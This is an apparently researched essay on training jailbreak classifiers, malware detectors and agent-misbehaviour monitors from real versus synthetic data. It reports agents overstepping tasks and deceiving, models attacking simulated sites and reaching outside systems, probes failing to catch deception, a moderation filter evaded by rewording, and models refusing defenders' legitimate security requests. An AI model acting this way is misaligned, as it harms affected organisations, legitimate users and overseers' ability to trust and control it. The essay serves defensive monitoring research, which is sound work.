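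A team also has to notice when its classifier is out of date, and the attacks it misses don't trigger an alert. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests a detection method that needs no labels. The method compares the classifier's latest scores with an earlier set and raises an alarm when the two distributions differ too much. It detected 86.8% of shifts, and with windows of 100 prompts, detection took about 40 prompts on average. But these shifts replaced a harmless stream with mostly harmful prompts, a far bigger change than a few users picking up a new jailbreak. On varied traffic like that of a real service, false alarms rose more than fivefold unless Leong recalibrated the method.

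### A classifier can learn where an example came from

Another reason to be somewhat cautious about the very low miss rates in JailbreaksOverTime is that a detector could do well by learning to tell where the prompts came from. Nearly all the attacks are forum templates with inserted requests, while the harmless prompts are WildChat messages.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how well classifiers do on datasets they weren't trained on. The usual procedure pools several datasets, shuffles them and holds back a share for testing, so every test prompt has similar prompts in the training data. Fomin instead used leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, which trains a classifier on all the datasets except one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset.

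The benchmark has about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, and the classifiers are probes on a model's activations. On Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC was 0.996 with the usual procedure and 0.912 when whole datasets were left out of training. This means that, given one attack and one harmless prompt, the probe scored the harmless prompt as more likely to be an attack 8.8% of the time, up from 0.4%. Three other models showed gaps of 8 to 16.5 points. The effect varied widely by dataset. One dataset contains only harmless emails from the energy company Enron. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of the test emails when it had trained on others from that dataset, and 17.4% when it had seen none of them.

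A jailbreak classifier can easily learn to use a prompt's source as a clue to its label. Of the 17 datasets in Fomin's evaluation (counting two merged datasets as one), six contained only attacks and five contained only harmless prompts, so the source of any prompt in these 11 reveals its label. The sources are also easy to recognise. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the same activations 89% of the time, and 96.6% of the time after a program converted the activations into more interpretable features.

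A small calculation shows what can go wrong when all the attacks are synthetic and all the harmless prompts are real. Suppose a classifier for cyberattack requests uses two clues, which are independent within each class:

- **Content:** 80% of attacks and 10% of harmless prompts mention getting into someone else's system.
- **Style:** 95% of the synthetic attacks have the tidy phrasing of text written by a model, and 5% of the real harmless prompts do.

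If the two classes are the same size, the odds that a prompt is an attack start at 1. Suspicious content multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.1 = 8, and its absence multiplies them by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. Tidy phrasing multiplies them by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and its absence divides them by 19.

Suppose a human attacker asks, in untidy prose, how to get into someone else's system. The odds of an attack are 8/19, or 0.42, which is a probability of 30%, so the request gets through. If a student has a chatbot polish a harmless question, the odds are 0.22 × 19, or about 4.2, which is a probability of 81%, so the classifier flags it. Style outweighs content in every combination, so the classifier just flags tidy prompts.

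On test data from the same two sources, this classifier misses 5% of attacks and flags 5% of harmless prompts. If only 5% of human attackers write tidily, it will miss 95% of their attacks. A classifier that used content alone would miss 20% of attacks and flag 10% of harmless prompts, so it would do far better in use despite its worse test results.

Using real attacks doesn't remove the problem. Every bounty example in SusFactor's training set is an attack and every WildChat example is harmless, so the classifier can learn to treat bounty hunters' habits as a sign of an attack. The remedy is to get both kinds of example from each source. WildJailbreak does this with its hard negatives, and Anthropic does it by having a model write both the harmful and the harmless prompts for Constitutional Classifiers. A bounty programme could ask its researchers for harmless prompts that use the same tricks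 as their attacks.

Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts like these cause the whole gap, and the results don't prove it. Removing 14 features that depended on particular datasets changed AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features compensated. The gap was also substantial for datasets containing both classes. Some of it must come from differences between the attacks themselves, since a classifier trained only on role-play is unlikely to recognise an instruction hidden in an email. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and the best improved accuracy by 0.7 points. Until someone finds a better one, a team can at least test on sources it didn't train on, as *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) does by training on four sources of jailbreaks and testing on five others.

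Studies of prompt injection, hiding instructions in material that a model reads, suggest that the form of the training examples can matter more than the exact attacks. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) tested a detector trained on synthetic data from GPT-4. It averaged an AUROC of 0.97 on a dataset of single prompts but 0.57, close to guessing, on AgentDojo, where an AI agent meets the injections while using tools. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compared already trained detectors and traced their ranking to their training data where that was public. The best detector on both agent benchmarks had been trained on structured tool output with planted instructions, the same form as the benchmark inputs. Its developers had removed the evaluation texts from its training data, so it hadn't memorised them.

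### When synthetic attacks can be enough

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, give a mathematical account of coverage. Let *p*(*x*) be how often an input *x* occurs in real use and *q*(*x*) how often the generator produces it, and assume that the correct label for *x* is the same in both. In the simplest case, there is a constant *C* such that *p*(*x*) ≤ *C* *q*(*x*) for every input. Each input that the classifier gets wrong then counts at most *C* times as much in real use as in the synthetic data, so

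real error rate ≤ *C* × synthetic error rate.

If suffixes appear in 10% of real attacks but only 0.1% of synthetic ones, *C* is at least 100. A classifier that misses every suffix attack and catches everything else would then miss 0.1% of the synthetic attacks and 10% of the real ones. One reason to generate a lot of synthetic data of the same kind is that it will give the classifier more suffixes to learn from.

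If the generator never produces suffix attacks, no value of *C* works. Two classifiers can then agree on every synthetic example but disagree on every suffix attack, so no amount of synthetic data will show which is better. Odunlami and colleagues prove that, without further restrictions on the classifier, it can be nearly perfect on synthetic data and nearly always wrong on inputs the generator doesn't cover.

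Odunlami and colleagues experimented on images, not text. They used four image generators to recreate photographs of big cats and bears, producing 32,200 synthetic images. They then built a classifier that misclassified at most 0.5% of synthetic images but up to 99.25% of real ones, by deliberately training it on real photographs with the wrong labels. Ordinary training would almost certainly never produce such a classifier. When they trained 90 architectures normally, on synthetic images alone, those that made fewer errors on synthetic images generally made fewer on real ones too. They recommend large synthetic training sets and thorough validation on real data.

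The reassuring part of this result probably applies less well to jailbreaks because attackers, unlike bears, adapt to fool the classifier. They keep trying until something gets through, and then they share it. Inputs that the generator missed will therefore turn up more often than they did in past attacks.

Other evidence also suggests that coverage matters. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) trained chat models to draft an answer and check it for harm before replying. Adding machine-generated prompts from three attack methods to WildJailbreak made a model more resistant to two other methods, TAP and ReNeLLM, that were absent from its training. But the larger mixture also had about 80,000 examples, compared with 63,000, so quantity may have contributed. Peng and colleagues' earlier success with one observed jailbreak per strategy fits the same pattern, since the generator needed only one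 real example to cover each strategy.

Synthetic prompts can be harder to catch than human-written ones. In *NodeSyn* (2026), one safety classifier passed 56.35% of synthetic queries about self-harm as safe, compared with 13.69% of human-written queries. The synthetic queries had a more complex structure. A high pass rate alone doesn't make queries good training material, since a generator can also get past a classifier by writing less harmful queries.

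### An experiment that would settle the question

To separate authenticity from coverage, a team would have to replace the bounty attacks with the same number of synthetic ones. SusFactor's training set would be a good place to do it. Without the bounty attacks it has 65,509 examples, and the team could train one classifier on each of these versions:

| Added to the 65,509 examples | Purpose |
|---|---|
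| Nothing | Measures what any addition is worth |
| 3,426 bounty attacks | Provides the real attacks for comparison |
| 3,426 more WildJailbreak attacks | Tests whether quantity alone helps |
| 3,426 attacks from public tools, with the same mix of techniques as the bounty | Tests authenticity with coverage held equal |
| 3,426 variants generated from 100 bounty attacks | Tests whether seeding is enough |

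The synthetic attacks should match the bounty attacks in topic and length, and the team should check that the synthetic ones work. All the classifiers should start from a model that was not trained on any bounty submissions. The team should train each classifier with several random seeds and set its threshold so that every classifier flags the same share of real harmless traffic, say 1%.

The test attacks matter just as much. JailbreakBench can't show whether training on real attacks helps against human attackers, because machines wrote its jailbreaks. A better test would use bounty submissions made after the training data ends, by people whose work isn't in it, along with attacks from tools not used for training. If the classifier trained on matched synthetic attacks did as well on the later submissions as the one trained on real attacks, coverage would explain the gain. If it did clearly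 worse, human attackers would be doing something that the generators don't reproduce.

Such a test would need about 770 attacks per classifier to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 12% and a 17% miss rate, if each classifier were tested on a separate set. Testing both on the same attacks would reduce the number somewhat, but variants of one submission don't count as separate attacks, and 0DIN has verified only 874 submissions.

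Matching attackers' techniques also requires knowing what they are, which someone has to learn from real attacks. So even if synthetic attacks did equally well, a team would still need a source of information about new techniques, though it might not need the prompts themselves. 0DIN's free plan includes a dashboard that breaks down techniques, while the full prompts and answers require a paid plan.

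No published study appears to have run this experiment on jailbreaks. *Passing the Test You Trained On* addresses a fairly similar question, but the detectors it compares differ in more than their training data. In their 2026 work on steering, Deshpande and colleagues did swap one set of training examples for another, but they studied behaviours such as hallucination. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) compared human and synthetic text more directly, for classifying software requirements. On F1, a score that reflects both misses and false alarms, the best synthetic data beat human-written data by 7.8 points for identifying security requirements but lost by 9.5 points for functional ones. Using the best synthetic version for each task tilts this comparison towards synthetic data, but the split result is still a reason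 to report jailbreak results by type rather than as a single average.

0DIN is best placed to run the missing comparison, since it has the bounty attacks, the training code and a steady supply of new submissions to test on. SusFactor has only 560 million parameters, so a few dozen training runs should be affordable.

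## Does a malware detector need live malware?

Security researchers have trained malware detectors on real attacks for more than twenty years, much longer than AI companies have trained jailbreak classifiers. They have found several ways to share the information needed to train a detector without sharing working malware, so many teams don't need to hold live samples. Somebody still has to hold and measure real samples, because generated malware has worked better as a supplement to real malware than as a replacement.

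What a team needs depends on how its detector works. A static detector examines a program file without running it. A behavioural detector reads a log of what the program does when it runs, such as opening files or starting other programs.

### Live files, disarmed files and features

The simplest way to share malware is as live files, which do damage if someone runs them. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) reports that VirusShare, a public archive, had 41,680,896 malware files available for download. A team with live files can measure anything about them, run them, and develop new detection methods. An attacker who downloads the same files gets working malware, though antivirus products probably recognise most of it by then. The team must also store the files safely and check that it can legally hold them.

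Sophos and ReversingLabs, two security companies, removed some of this risk by disarming the files first. *SOREL-20M* (Harang and Rudd, 2020) describes their dataset of nearly 20 million Windows programs, collected between 2017 and 2019. Anyone can download the 9,919,251 malware files in it. In each one, the companies set two header fields to zero, one for the type of processor and one for the Windows environment that the program needs, which stops the file from running. The rest of the file is intact, so a static detector can still learn nearly everything from it. But only the malware has zeros in those fields, so a careless team could train a detector that just looks for zeros. Teams can avoid this problem by using the published header information instead, which Sophos extracted before it changed the files.

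Disarming malware is a modest barrier to an attacker, because all the malicious code is still there. Sophos AI accepts in *Sophos-ReversingLabs (SOREL) 20 Million sample malware dataset* (2020) that someone with enough knowledge, skill and time could get the files running again. Its better argument is that attackers can get malware more easily elsewhere. The samples had also circulated for some time, and Sophos expected the servers controlling them to be gone and antivirus companies to recognise nearly all of them.

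The companies withheld all the harmless files over concerns about intellectual property. Software companies may object when someone gives away their programs, while malware authors are unlikely to. The missing files hamper research because an outsider can test how much of the malware a new way of measuring files catches, but needs another source of harmless programs to find out how many false alarms it raises.

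A third option is to share only features, which are measurements of each file. The first EMBER dataset, which the security company Endgame released in 2018, has features for 1.1 million files but not the files themselves. EMBER2024 does the same for 3,238,315 Windows, Android, Linux and PDF files collected between September 2023 and December 2024. For a Windows program, the features are 2,568 numbers. They include how often each byte value occurs, the contents of the headers, and counts of telltale pieces of text such as web addresses.

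Features are enough to train a good static detector. Joyce and colleagues trained one with LightGBM, a standard method that combines many decision trees, and it caught 94.5% of malware at a 1% false positive rate. But other researchers can use only the measurements the publishers chose. The EMBER team has revised its list of features twice, and each time it had to go back to the original files.

An attacker can't rebuild a program from byte counts, but EMBER2024 also includes each file's hash, a fingerprint that identifies it exactly. Joyce and colleagues published code that uses these hashes to download the files from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. The code only works with a VirusTotal access key, so in practice VirusTotal decides who gets the malware. Attackers can also use the features, along with a published detector, to study which changes to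 a file avoid detection. In a survey of papers that cite the first EMBER dataset, about 18% studied attacks on machine-learning defences. Most of that work is presumably by academics who want to improve the defences, but the dataset is equally available to attackers.

Text is harder to share in these forms. Changing two fields can't disarm a jailbreak, because its wording is what makes it work. A team can remove the harmful request and share the surrounding template, but the template still works once someone inserts a new request. The closest thing to EMBER's features would be a model's activations for each prompt, which are useful only for probes on that model. A team sharing them would also have to check how much of the original text someone could reconstruct.

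### Behaviour logs depend on where the malware ran

A behaviour log describes an attack but contains no malicious code, so an attacker who obtains the log doesn't get the means to carry out the attack. Researchers usually make these logs by running malware in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records everything a program does. This method is convenient, but a detector trained on sandbox logs can make serious mistakes.

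*ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared sandbox logs with about a million logs that an antivirus company had recorded on its customers' computers. These logs covered 26,000 programs, and the malicious ones had got past the company's defences and infected the computers.

| Logs used for training | Logs used for testing | Malware caught at 1% false positives |
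|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | About 95% |
| Sandbox | Real computers | About 17% |
| Real computers | Real computers | About 49% |

The malware in the sandboxes was genuine, so synthetic attacks didn't cause the drop from 95% to 17%. One cause is that many malicious programs stop if they detect a sandbox. This leaves a very short log, and the detector learns that short logs mean malware, which isn't true on real computers. Another cause is that related programs behave almost identically in a sandbox but differently from one real computer to the next.

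The programs in the real logs were also harder to classify. Antivirus products run quick static checks first and send only the programs that these checks can't classify to the behavioural detector. When Kaya and colleagues adjusted the mix of sandbox samples to reflect this, the detection rate fell from 95% to about 60%. AI companies that use classifiers in stages, as Anthropic does, should expect a similar drop in deployment if they test the second classifier on ordinary traffic.

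Training on real logs instead of sandbox data raised the detection rate from 17% to 49%. The best refinements of the method that Kaya and colleagues tried added only 5 percentage points with sandbox training and 3 with real logs. Even a detector trained entirely on real logs missed about half of the malware.

Logs from real computers can include file names and other traces of their owners. Kaya and colleagues planned to release only their sandbox logs, but offered to let other researchers test detectors against the real ones. An AI company could similarly let outsiders submit a classifier to be tested on its flagged conversations, and send back only the error rates.

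### How dates and proportions distort the scores

A detector can also get an excellent score on real malware just because the test is unrealistic. The usual measure in this research is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged files that really are malware) with recall (the share of malware that the detector flags). If *TP* is the number of malware files caught, *FP* the number of false alarms and *FN* the number of misses, then

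F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*).

Suppose a detector catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless files. Among 1,000 files of which 100 are malware, it catches 80, misses 20 and raises 45 false alarms, which gives an F1 of 0.71. If 900 of the 1,000 are malware, it catches 720, misses 180 and raises 5 false alarms, so F1 rises to 0.89 even though the detector is no better.

Shuffling the files instead of splitting them by date also inflates scores, as it does for jailbreaks, because the detector trains on malware from the same years, and often the same families, as the test set. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) argued that these two mistakes had inflated published results for Android malware, where F1 scores reached 0.99.

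In an extended version, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) tested two well-known detectors on 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018. Drebin uses a simple linear model, and DeepDrebin applies a neural network to the same features. Estimates of the share of Android apps that are malicious ranged from about 6% to 16%, and the team chose 10%. The table gives F1 scores, with the same proportion of malware in training and testing.

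| Test | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled dates, 90% malware | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Shuffled dates, 10% malware | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–2018, 10% malware | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Kan and colleagues propose three rules for a fair test. Every training file should be older than every test file, the harmless and malicious test files should come from the same period, and the share of malware in the test should match real use. The second rule prevents a shortcut much like the one Fomin found in jailbreak datasets. If all the malware is older than the harmless apps, a detector can do well by recognising old versions of Android's programming tools.

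Four years without retraining is a harsh test, and few companies would wait that long. EMBER2024 better shows how a detector performs over a few months. Joyce and colleagues trained a detector on 52 weeks of files and tested it on files from the next 12, and its AUROC was still 0.997. It worked well on new versions of familiar malware.

The detector did worse on two harder groups of files. The first was 2,709 test files from 75 malware families that were absent from training. The second was a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal detected at first. Joyce and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as the threshold falls and the detector catches more malware. Out of a possible 1, the detector scored 0.997 on the ordinary test, 0.899 on the new families and 0.572 on the challenge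 set.

Some of this decline occurs because precision falls when malware is rare. The ordinary test had equal numbers of malicious and harmless files, while each harder group was mixed with 303,000 harmless ones. But the detector scored much higher on the new families than on the challenge set, even though the new families had fewer than half as many malicious files, so the challenge files are also harder to detect. The AUROC supports this, since a harmless file outscored a malicious one in about 0.3% of pairs on the ordinary test and 4.6% on the challenge set.

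AI companies could build a similar set from jailbreaks that their classifiers missed and somebody found later, but it would still leave out the attacks that nobody found. EMBER2024 has this problem too, because it labels a file harmless if no antivirus product flags it at least 30 days after it first appeared.

### Generated malware helps most with rare families

The strongest case for generating more malware samples is that some malware is too rare to provide many training examples. Of the 6,787 named families in EMBER2024's training and test files, 3,124 have five files or fewer, while 12 account for about a third of all the malicious files.

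Rollinson and Polatidis (2025) make the most direct comparison of real and generated data in *LLM-Generated Samples for Android Malware Detection*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, on real records from three malware families, with 50 records from each of two families and 150 from the third. The model then wrote new records, which listed features such as permissions and counts of system calls. None was a runnable program. For a banking trojan called BankBot, the process turned 50 real records into 392 synthetic ones. OpenAI's moderation system rejected the training data until the researchers replaced words such as "malware" with neutral ones.

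Rollinson and Polatidis trained five kinds of classifier on real malware records, on real and synthetic records together, and on synthetic records alone. Real data gave nearly perfect detection, and adding synthetic data made the results slightly worse. Synthetic data alone gave mixed results that depended on the malware family and on how the researchers fine-tuned the generator.

This is decent evidence against relying on generated records alone, but it can't show whether they help when data is scarce. Real data already gave nearly perfect detection, so adding generated records could hardly improve it. Those scores may also be too high, because the researchers picked harmless apps without regard to date and used equal numbers of harmless and malicious apps. Kan and colleagues warn against both practices in their rules.

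Generated data seems more useful for rare malware. *Generating Synthetic Malware Samples Using Generative AI* (2025) describes a system that reduces programs to sequences of basic processor instructions and trains generators to produce more such sequences. Adding sequences from a diffusion model, a kind of generator often used for images, improved classification of the rare classes by up to 60% on average. This gain came from adding synthetic data to real data, and its size depends on how poor the results were before.

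A team could instead generate working malware by altering real samples until they escape a detector, and then train the detector on those. *Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt this method. The team has to run each variant to check that it still works. The search may produce near-copies or nothing, and it needs a good detector to guide it, which a team facing a new malware family doesn't have. Small changes to existing code also won't prepare a detector for a family that switches to a different technique. A more basic objection is that the defenders would be creating new malware that existing products miss.

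Rullo's alternative produces training examples without creating a program. It starts with a detector that has been trained on other malware and represents each file as a list of numbers. It shifts the lists for typical harmless files in directions that distinguish malware from harmless software, then trains the detector on the shifted lists as if they came from malware. This resembles the steering method that Deshpande and colleagues used to generate bad answers. In experiments on real malware families, Rullo's method improved detection of variants that the detector hadn't seen. It reduces the need for new samples, but the detector still has to learn from a large collection of real malware first.

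### A cyber-misuse classifier needs examples of defensive work

An AI company's classifier for cyberattack requests has a harder job than a malware detector in one respect, because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing, while malware and harmless software usually do different things. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) gives the example of a security team that scans its network for openings to close them, when a criminal may run the same scan to get in. The paper says that the people who ask AI models for this kind of help are overwhelmingly developers, students and defenders. The classifier therefore needs real defensive work among its hard negatives.

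*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this kind of confusion affects defenders, using 2,390 conversations from a US competition in which student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, all of which were legitimate. The rate was 34.3% for analysing malware and 43.8% for system hardening, which means closing off weaknesses before an attacker finds them. The models date from 2024, so current rates may be quite different. The refusals came from the chat models themselves, not from separate classifiers, and the count includes answers too vague to be useful.

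The models refused 21.8% of requests in which the defender claimed to have permission, for example by mentioning the competition, and 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers reworded the requests to remove the claims, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%, so the claims themselves seem to explain most of the difference. Judging from the percentages, only about 135 conversations included such a claim, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

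Real attack data could make this problem worse. Attackers often pretend to be penetration testers, people whom a company pays to break into its own systems, so a classifier could learn to treat a claim of permission as a sign of an attack, much as SusFactor could learn to treat bounty hunters' habits as one. The remedy is again to add harmless examples, in this case requests from real defenders who mention their authorisation. Competitions like this one are a good source of such requests, and companies could also ask their own security staff and willing customers for them. The classifier shouldn't treat a claim of permission as proof of innocence either, since anyone can make one.

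Oathout and colleagues at Scale AI, which sells this kind of testing, suggest labelling the request separately from the answer. Their graders judge the request before they read the answer, because a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look malicious. The graders then judge how much closer the answer would bring someone to causing harm. The team also writes four versions of each topic to check that a model becomes more cautious as the risk increases. Sets like these would also make good training data for a classifier, because only the risk changes between versions.

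### Removing attack material from the main model

A company can train its classifier on real attacks and keep them out of its main model's training data. The classifier only produces a score, so it can learn to recognise a request for an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) without being used to write one. The main model writes code for users, and training it on attack material can make it better at attacking.

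Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, has measured part of this effect in Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model is Kimi K3 with much more training, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot found hacking ability rose as this training continued, and traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both before releasing the model and kept ordinary programming tasks.

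The company then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model was given the source code, a short hint and three attempts to write an exploit that let it run code of its choice. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

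The removal doubled the model's failure rate on the tasks, from 9.5% to 19%, but it prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. The rest presumably came from better general programming ability. Filtering the training data can weaken a model's hacking ability, but it doesn't replace controls on how people use the ability that remains. It probably also makes the model less useful to defenders, since material about finding flaws helps a model fix them.

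Moonshot had fewer options than a company that runs its model only on its own servers. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, so people can run it on their own computers without any classifier Moonshot might add. A company with a closed model can filter attacks out of the main model's training data and use them to train a classifier that it puts in front of the model. If that classifier is a probe, the two measures could interfere, because a probe relies on the main model's activations. If the main model had learned very little about attacks, those activations might contain less information for the probe to use. Kimi K3.1 Pro has learned much more than that, scoring 81% on a test of writing exploits.

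## Can monitors of AI agents learn from staged misbehaviour?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands or browsing websites, often for hours without human input. Companies that use agents have to watch for misbehaviour by the model itself, which jailbreak classifiers and malware detectors don't cover. An agent may deceive its user or overstep its task, for instance by breaking into a system without authorisation. Serious cases are rare, so teams mostly train their monitors on misbehaviour that somebody invented or provoked.

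### How rare the real cases are

OpenAI monitored tens of millions of sessions run by its own coding agents over five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. No real session reached the highest severity level, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate alerts, or at most one in 10,000, and many of those came from staff who were deliberately testing the system. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but this is a fairly weak test because employees report only what they notice.

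*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of real cases, leaves out evaluations designed to provoke misbehaviour. In 25 of its incidents, the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone. No agent in those incidents effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs. A team that wants to catch that behaviour has no real examples to train on, though an agent that succeeded might never have been catalogued.

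Milder misbehaviour is much more common. Anthropic looked for training episodes in which a model recognised a rule, argued its way around it and then broke it. Across five Claude models, a classifier flagged 1.7% to 4.1% of episodes. These could provide plenty of genuine training examples, but Anthropic says it's unclear how closely the mild cases relate to the serious ones. A monitor trained on agents that skip instructions may not recognise one that attacks a company.

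A team that needs examples of serious misbehaviour can have a model write fictional transcripts, instruct a model to lie, put it in a situation that tempts it, or train it to misbehave. Anthropic did the last of these by training a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that allowed cheating. The company then simulated an attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and datasets. The altered model attacked the simulated site in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did.

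Ordinary models will also misbehave in some simulations. In one that imitated a hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. But whenever a model took such an action there, its written reasoning correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. A monitor trained on these transcripts learns from models that treat the stakes as unreal, and models may behave differently when they treat the stakes as real.

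### Synthetic conversations can train a useful probe

The most encouraging evidence for staged data comes from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. The researchers used synthetic conversations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to train probes to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as those about medical problems.

When the researchers simply asked GPT-4o for examples, it used particular words to signal whether the stakes were high. They therefore had it first invent a wide range of situations, then write messages for each in varying tones, lengths, languages and styles. They also removed examples that a word-counting classifier could label from giveaways such as "minor" or "trivial".

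The probes read the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. On six outside datasets, their mean AUROC was above 0.91. People wrote five of the datasets, including doctors' conversations with patients and hostile prompts from red-teamers.

Real traffic would probably be harder than the test data, because the researchers discarded ambiguous examples, which a monitor is most likely to get wrong. Even with those examples removed, at a 1% false positive rate the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so the probes may partly have learned GPT-4o's particular criteria for high stakes, though human checks agreed well with its labels.

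Adding just 32 real examples from the setting where the probe would be used, half of them high-stakes, still improved the probe considerably. Even when 256 real examples were available, probes trained on both real and synthetic data did better than probes trained on the real examples alone.

### Deception probes failed on other kinds of deception

An experiment with five smaller open models produced a far worse result. It used three datasets from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. Each contains both honest and deceptive responses from a 70-billion-parameter model. One dataset has the model play a character, another involves insider trading, and the third covers sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test.

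The researcher fed these responses to models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, trained a linear probe on each dataset and tested it on the other two. Within a dataset, each model's mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. Across datasets, the mean of the 30 tests was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing.

The five probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging had AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273, so they usually scored an honest answer as more deceptive than a dishonest one. The other 25 results average about 0.52, close to chance, so the failure was general. Reversing the five probes' scores would have raised their AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.84, but a team would need labelled examples of the new behaviour, which it lacks, to know that it should reverse them.

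Variety in the training data probably explains part of the difference between the two experiments. GPT-4o's conversations covered many situations and styles, and the researchers removed the most obvious verbal clues. Each deception dataset covers one kind of situation, with free-form dialogue in the role-play set and multiple-choice answers in the sandbagging set.

Within the sandbagging data, probes had an AUROC between 0.99 and 1 on every model, even the smallest, so they may have relied on a superficial clue. The clue couldn't have been just which dataset a response came from, as it could in many of Fomin's jailbreak datasets, because each deception dataset contains both honest and deceptive responses. But a feature that separates honest from deceptive responses in one dataset can be irrelevant in another, or indicate the opposite.

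Deception is also harder to recognise from text alone than high stakes are. A message about chest pain is plainly high-stakes, whoever wrote it. But whether an answer is deceptive depends on what the model knows, so the same wrong answer can be a lie from one model and a mistake from another.

This points to a weakness in the deception experiment. The five small models were reading responses that a larger model had written, and weren't deceiving anyone. If a model's activations contain a signal that it is lying, that signal may not appear in another model that reads the lie. The result is therefore weak evidence about Apollo's own probes, which read the 70-billion-parameter model, and the researcher doesn't claim that those probes fail. Model size alone seems less likely to explain the result, since the high-stakes probes also worked on smaller models.

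The two experiments differ in all these ways, so comparing them doesn't show which difference matters most. A team could find out more by training a deception probe on a dozen unrelated kinds of staged lie and testing it on a thirteenth, using the activations of the model that is lying. Until a probe passes this kind of test, a high AUROC on staged deception is poor evidence that it will catch real deception.

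### Google DeepMind's mix of real and synthetic data

Kramár and colleagues built probes for Gemini that monitor users' requests rather than agents, but their work is useful here because they describe which kinds of data they used at each stage.

| Data | Where it came from | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Redacted user traffic and existing Gemini datasets | Training, setting thresholds, testing |
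| Harmless security questions | Security experts | Training, testing |
| Harmless multi-turn security conversations | Synthetic | Training, testing |
| Very long harmless prompts | Redacted coding requests with public code added | Testing only |
| Short attacks | Security experts | Training, setting thresholds, testing |
| Multi-turn attacks | Synthetic | Training, testing |
| Very long attacks | Short attacks with public code added | Testing only |
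| Known jailbreaks | Published techniques applied to short attacks | Testing only |
| Reworded attacks | Short attacks rewritten by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Testing only |

The user traffic supplied only harmless examples, and the attacks came from experts or models. For ordinary prompts, the team trained on traffic from one Google product and tested on traffic from another.

The next table gives miss rates for the simplest probe, the one the team selected for further experiments, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a monitor with written instructions.

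| Attacks | Simplest probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Reworded | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The selected probe handles very long prompts well even though it was trained only on short ones. Its design largely makes up for the missing data. It computes scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest, rather than averaging over the whole prompt. Training a different probe directly on long prompts also worked, but training then took 22 times the computing resources.

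Multi-turn attacks are more worrying for a team that depends on synthetic data. The selected probe missed about a quarter of those in the test, even though it had been trained on synthetic ones. It also flagged 11.5% of the harmless multi-turn conversations, although there were only about 61 of these, judging by the percentages. Agents' transcripts are long and multi-turn, so this weakness could matter a good deal for monitoring agents.

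### Companies now have some real transcripts

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. To look for more cases, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including those from evaluations, training and its own red team. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review.

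The search found four serious incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about. An earlier, much smaller scan had missed one of them. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that this incident dated from January and that Anthropic didn't discover it until August. The count of four also doesn't cover every kind of misbehaviour in the transcripts, because the first scan looked only for internet access.

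OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents by mid-October 2026, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most took place in May or June, but OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later. The company has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, so it should find new cases sooner.

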